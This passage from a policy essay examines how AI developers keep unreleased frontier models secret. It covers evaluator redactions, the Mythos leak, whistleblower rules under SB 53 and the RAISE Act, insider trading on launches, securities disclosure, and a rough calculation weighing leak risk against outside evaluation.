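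Evaluators with deeper access seem to face more redaction. Anthropic could veto the whole of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the risk report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, mentions no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. An evaluator who learns more trade secrets has more to leave out, so a statement that nothing was redacted may only mean that the evaluator saw little.

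One remedy is to let someone else read the full version. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic already has a less confrontational method. For its April discussion of Mythos, it gave the redacted passages to its technical staff, planned to give them to some outside reviewers, and asked the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Publishing the outside reviewers' answers would help readers who cannot see the passages.

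### Leaks and whistleblowers

In March 2026, leaked documents revealed Mythos at least a week before Anthropic announced it. The model's existence had stayed secret for at most five weeks after staff began using it. The documents indicated that Mythos belonged to a new tier called Capybara, larger and more capable than the Opus models.

Rivals learned from the leak that a larger model had worked, much as Flerov learned from the missing physics papers that someone was working on a bomb. The leak did not include the weights, or a list of flaws for the maintainers of vulnerable software to repair. Unplanned leaks tend to give competitors a reason to hurry while giving defenders little they can use. A planned announcement can include test results, safeguards and a contact address.

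Employees can also reveal secrets deliberately, and SB 53 protects some of those who do. A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give monthly updates on its investigation of them. But the protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices alarming behaviour while using a model to write code may fall outside that group. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protections. The people who told a reporter in November 2026 about staff fears over unreleased models spoke anonymously.

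A whistleblower can tell a regulator that a particular model exists and is worth asking about, which is what the regulator most needs to know. Kwon and Casper doubt that whistleblowing can replace routine reporting. An insider has to recognise a problem, realise that it is legally relevant, and accept a risk to their career even if the law forbids retaliation. Staff are also more likely to report something that shocks them than a gradual loss of control over what a model is allowed to do.

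### Trading on a secret model

Insiders can make money from knowing about an unreleased model. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 30 cents that pays $1 if a company launches its next model by the end of the month. An employee who knows the launch will happen by then can more than triple their money by buying it. The purchase also pushes up the price, so other traders may infer the date. A company that wants to keep a launch date secret therefore has to control what its employees bet on as well as what they say.

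The chance to trade shares on the news is a larger temptation. The Glasswing launch partners included Nvidia, Broadcom and two companies that sell security software, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Some of their employees presumably knew weeks before investors did that an AI model had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That gave them an opportunity for insider trading, though there is no evidence here that anyone took it. Each company in a limited release adds people who could profit from the news, and they could trade a partner's shares even if the developer itself is not listed.

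A developer that sells its own shares to the public has further duties. US securities law does not generally require a company to announce an important fact as soon as it learns of it, so a listed developer could finish a model and stay silent. But it may not mislead investors with half-truths, and it could break the law by telling them that its latest product was its best model while staff were using a much stronger one. A public estimate that sounds more certain than the private one, like Anthropic's in August, also carries more legal risk once investors rely on it. The law on selective disclosure stops a listed company from telling favoured investors first, but still allows confidential briefings of testers and officials.

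Because these rules protect investors, a company might never have to disclose a dangerous model in a filing if the model matters little to profits, though it might have to disclose a harmless one that threatens a rival's business.

### How many people should know?

Telling only a few people about the model lowers the risk of theft and gives rivals less reason to hurry, though formal models of AI races give conflicting results on whether rivals behave more safely when they don't know about it. Telling more people brings in some who have no stake in the launch and gives officials and software maintainers time to prepare. A rough calculation suggests that these aims conflict less than they seem to.

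Suppose each person who knows about a model has a 0.1% chance per month of revealing it, by accident or on purpose. With 50 insiders, the chance of a leak in a given month is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. With 1,000 it is 63%. Suppose also that an outside evaluator has a 20% chance of noticing a serious problem that the staff have missed. Five independent evaluators would together have a 67% chance of noticing it, and adding them to the 50 insiders would raise the monthly risk of a leak by only about half a percentage point. If 1,000 employees already know, adding ten outsiders barely changes the risk.

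The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. Most of the risk comes from giving the model to the whole staff, which a company does for its own benefit. A developer that has already done so can hardly cite secrecy as a reason to exclude a few evaluators or officials.

The calculation may be too favourable to outsiders, for two reasons. Evaluators who use the same tests will miss the same problems, so five of them may notice little more than one would. An outside organisation may also be easier to break into than an AI company. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March, then probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. METR's staff now work on Anthropic's equipment, which should reduce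 this risk but makes them more dependent on the company they are judging.

What people learn matters as much as how many of them learn it. Rivals gain most from learning training methods, while the public mainly needs to know that a model exists, what harm it could do and whether the safeguards work. METR's agreement with Anthropic roughly follows this division, but the two kinds of information overlap. Evidence that AI is speeding up research includes details of the research, so if Anthropic hid its methods from competitors, it would also hide much of that evidence from everyone else.

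### The secrets that stayed secret

Nobody can work out from leaks how often companies manage to keep a model secret. Three known leaks could mean three failures among four secret models or among three hundred. Known leaks probably concern the most striking models, because staff and reporters have little to say about a modest improvement. Testimony has similar limits, because a source can describe only the projects they worked on.

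Evaluators with internal access can learn more, because they see models that nobody has leaked. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Adding the company's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that view much harder to defend. The internal models were therefore numerous and strong enough to change an outside estimate of how fast AI is improving.

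That evidence covers one company over eleven weeks and relies on data the company supplied. Evaluators with the same access at every frontier developer could count the unreleased models and supply the dates missing from the public release record.
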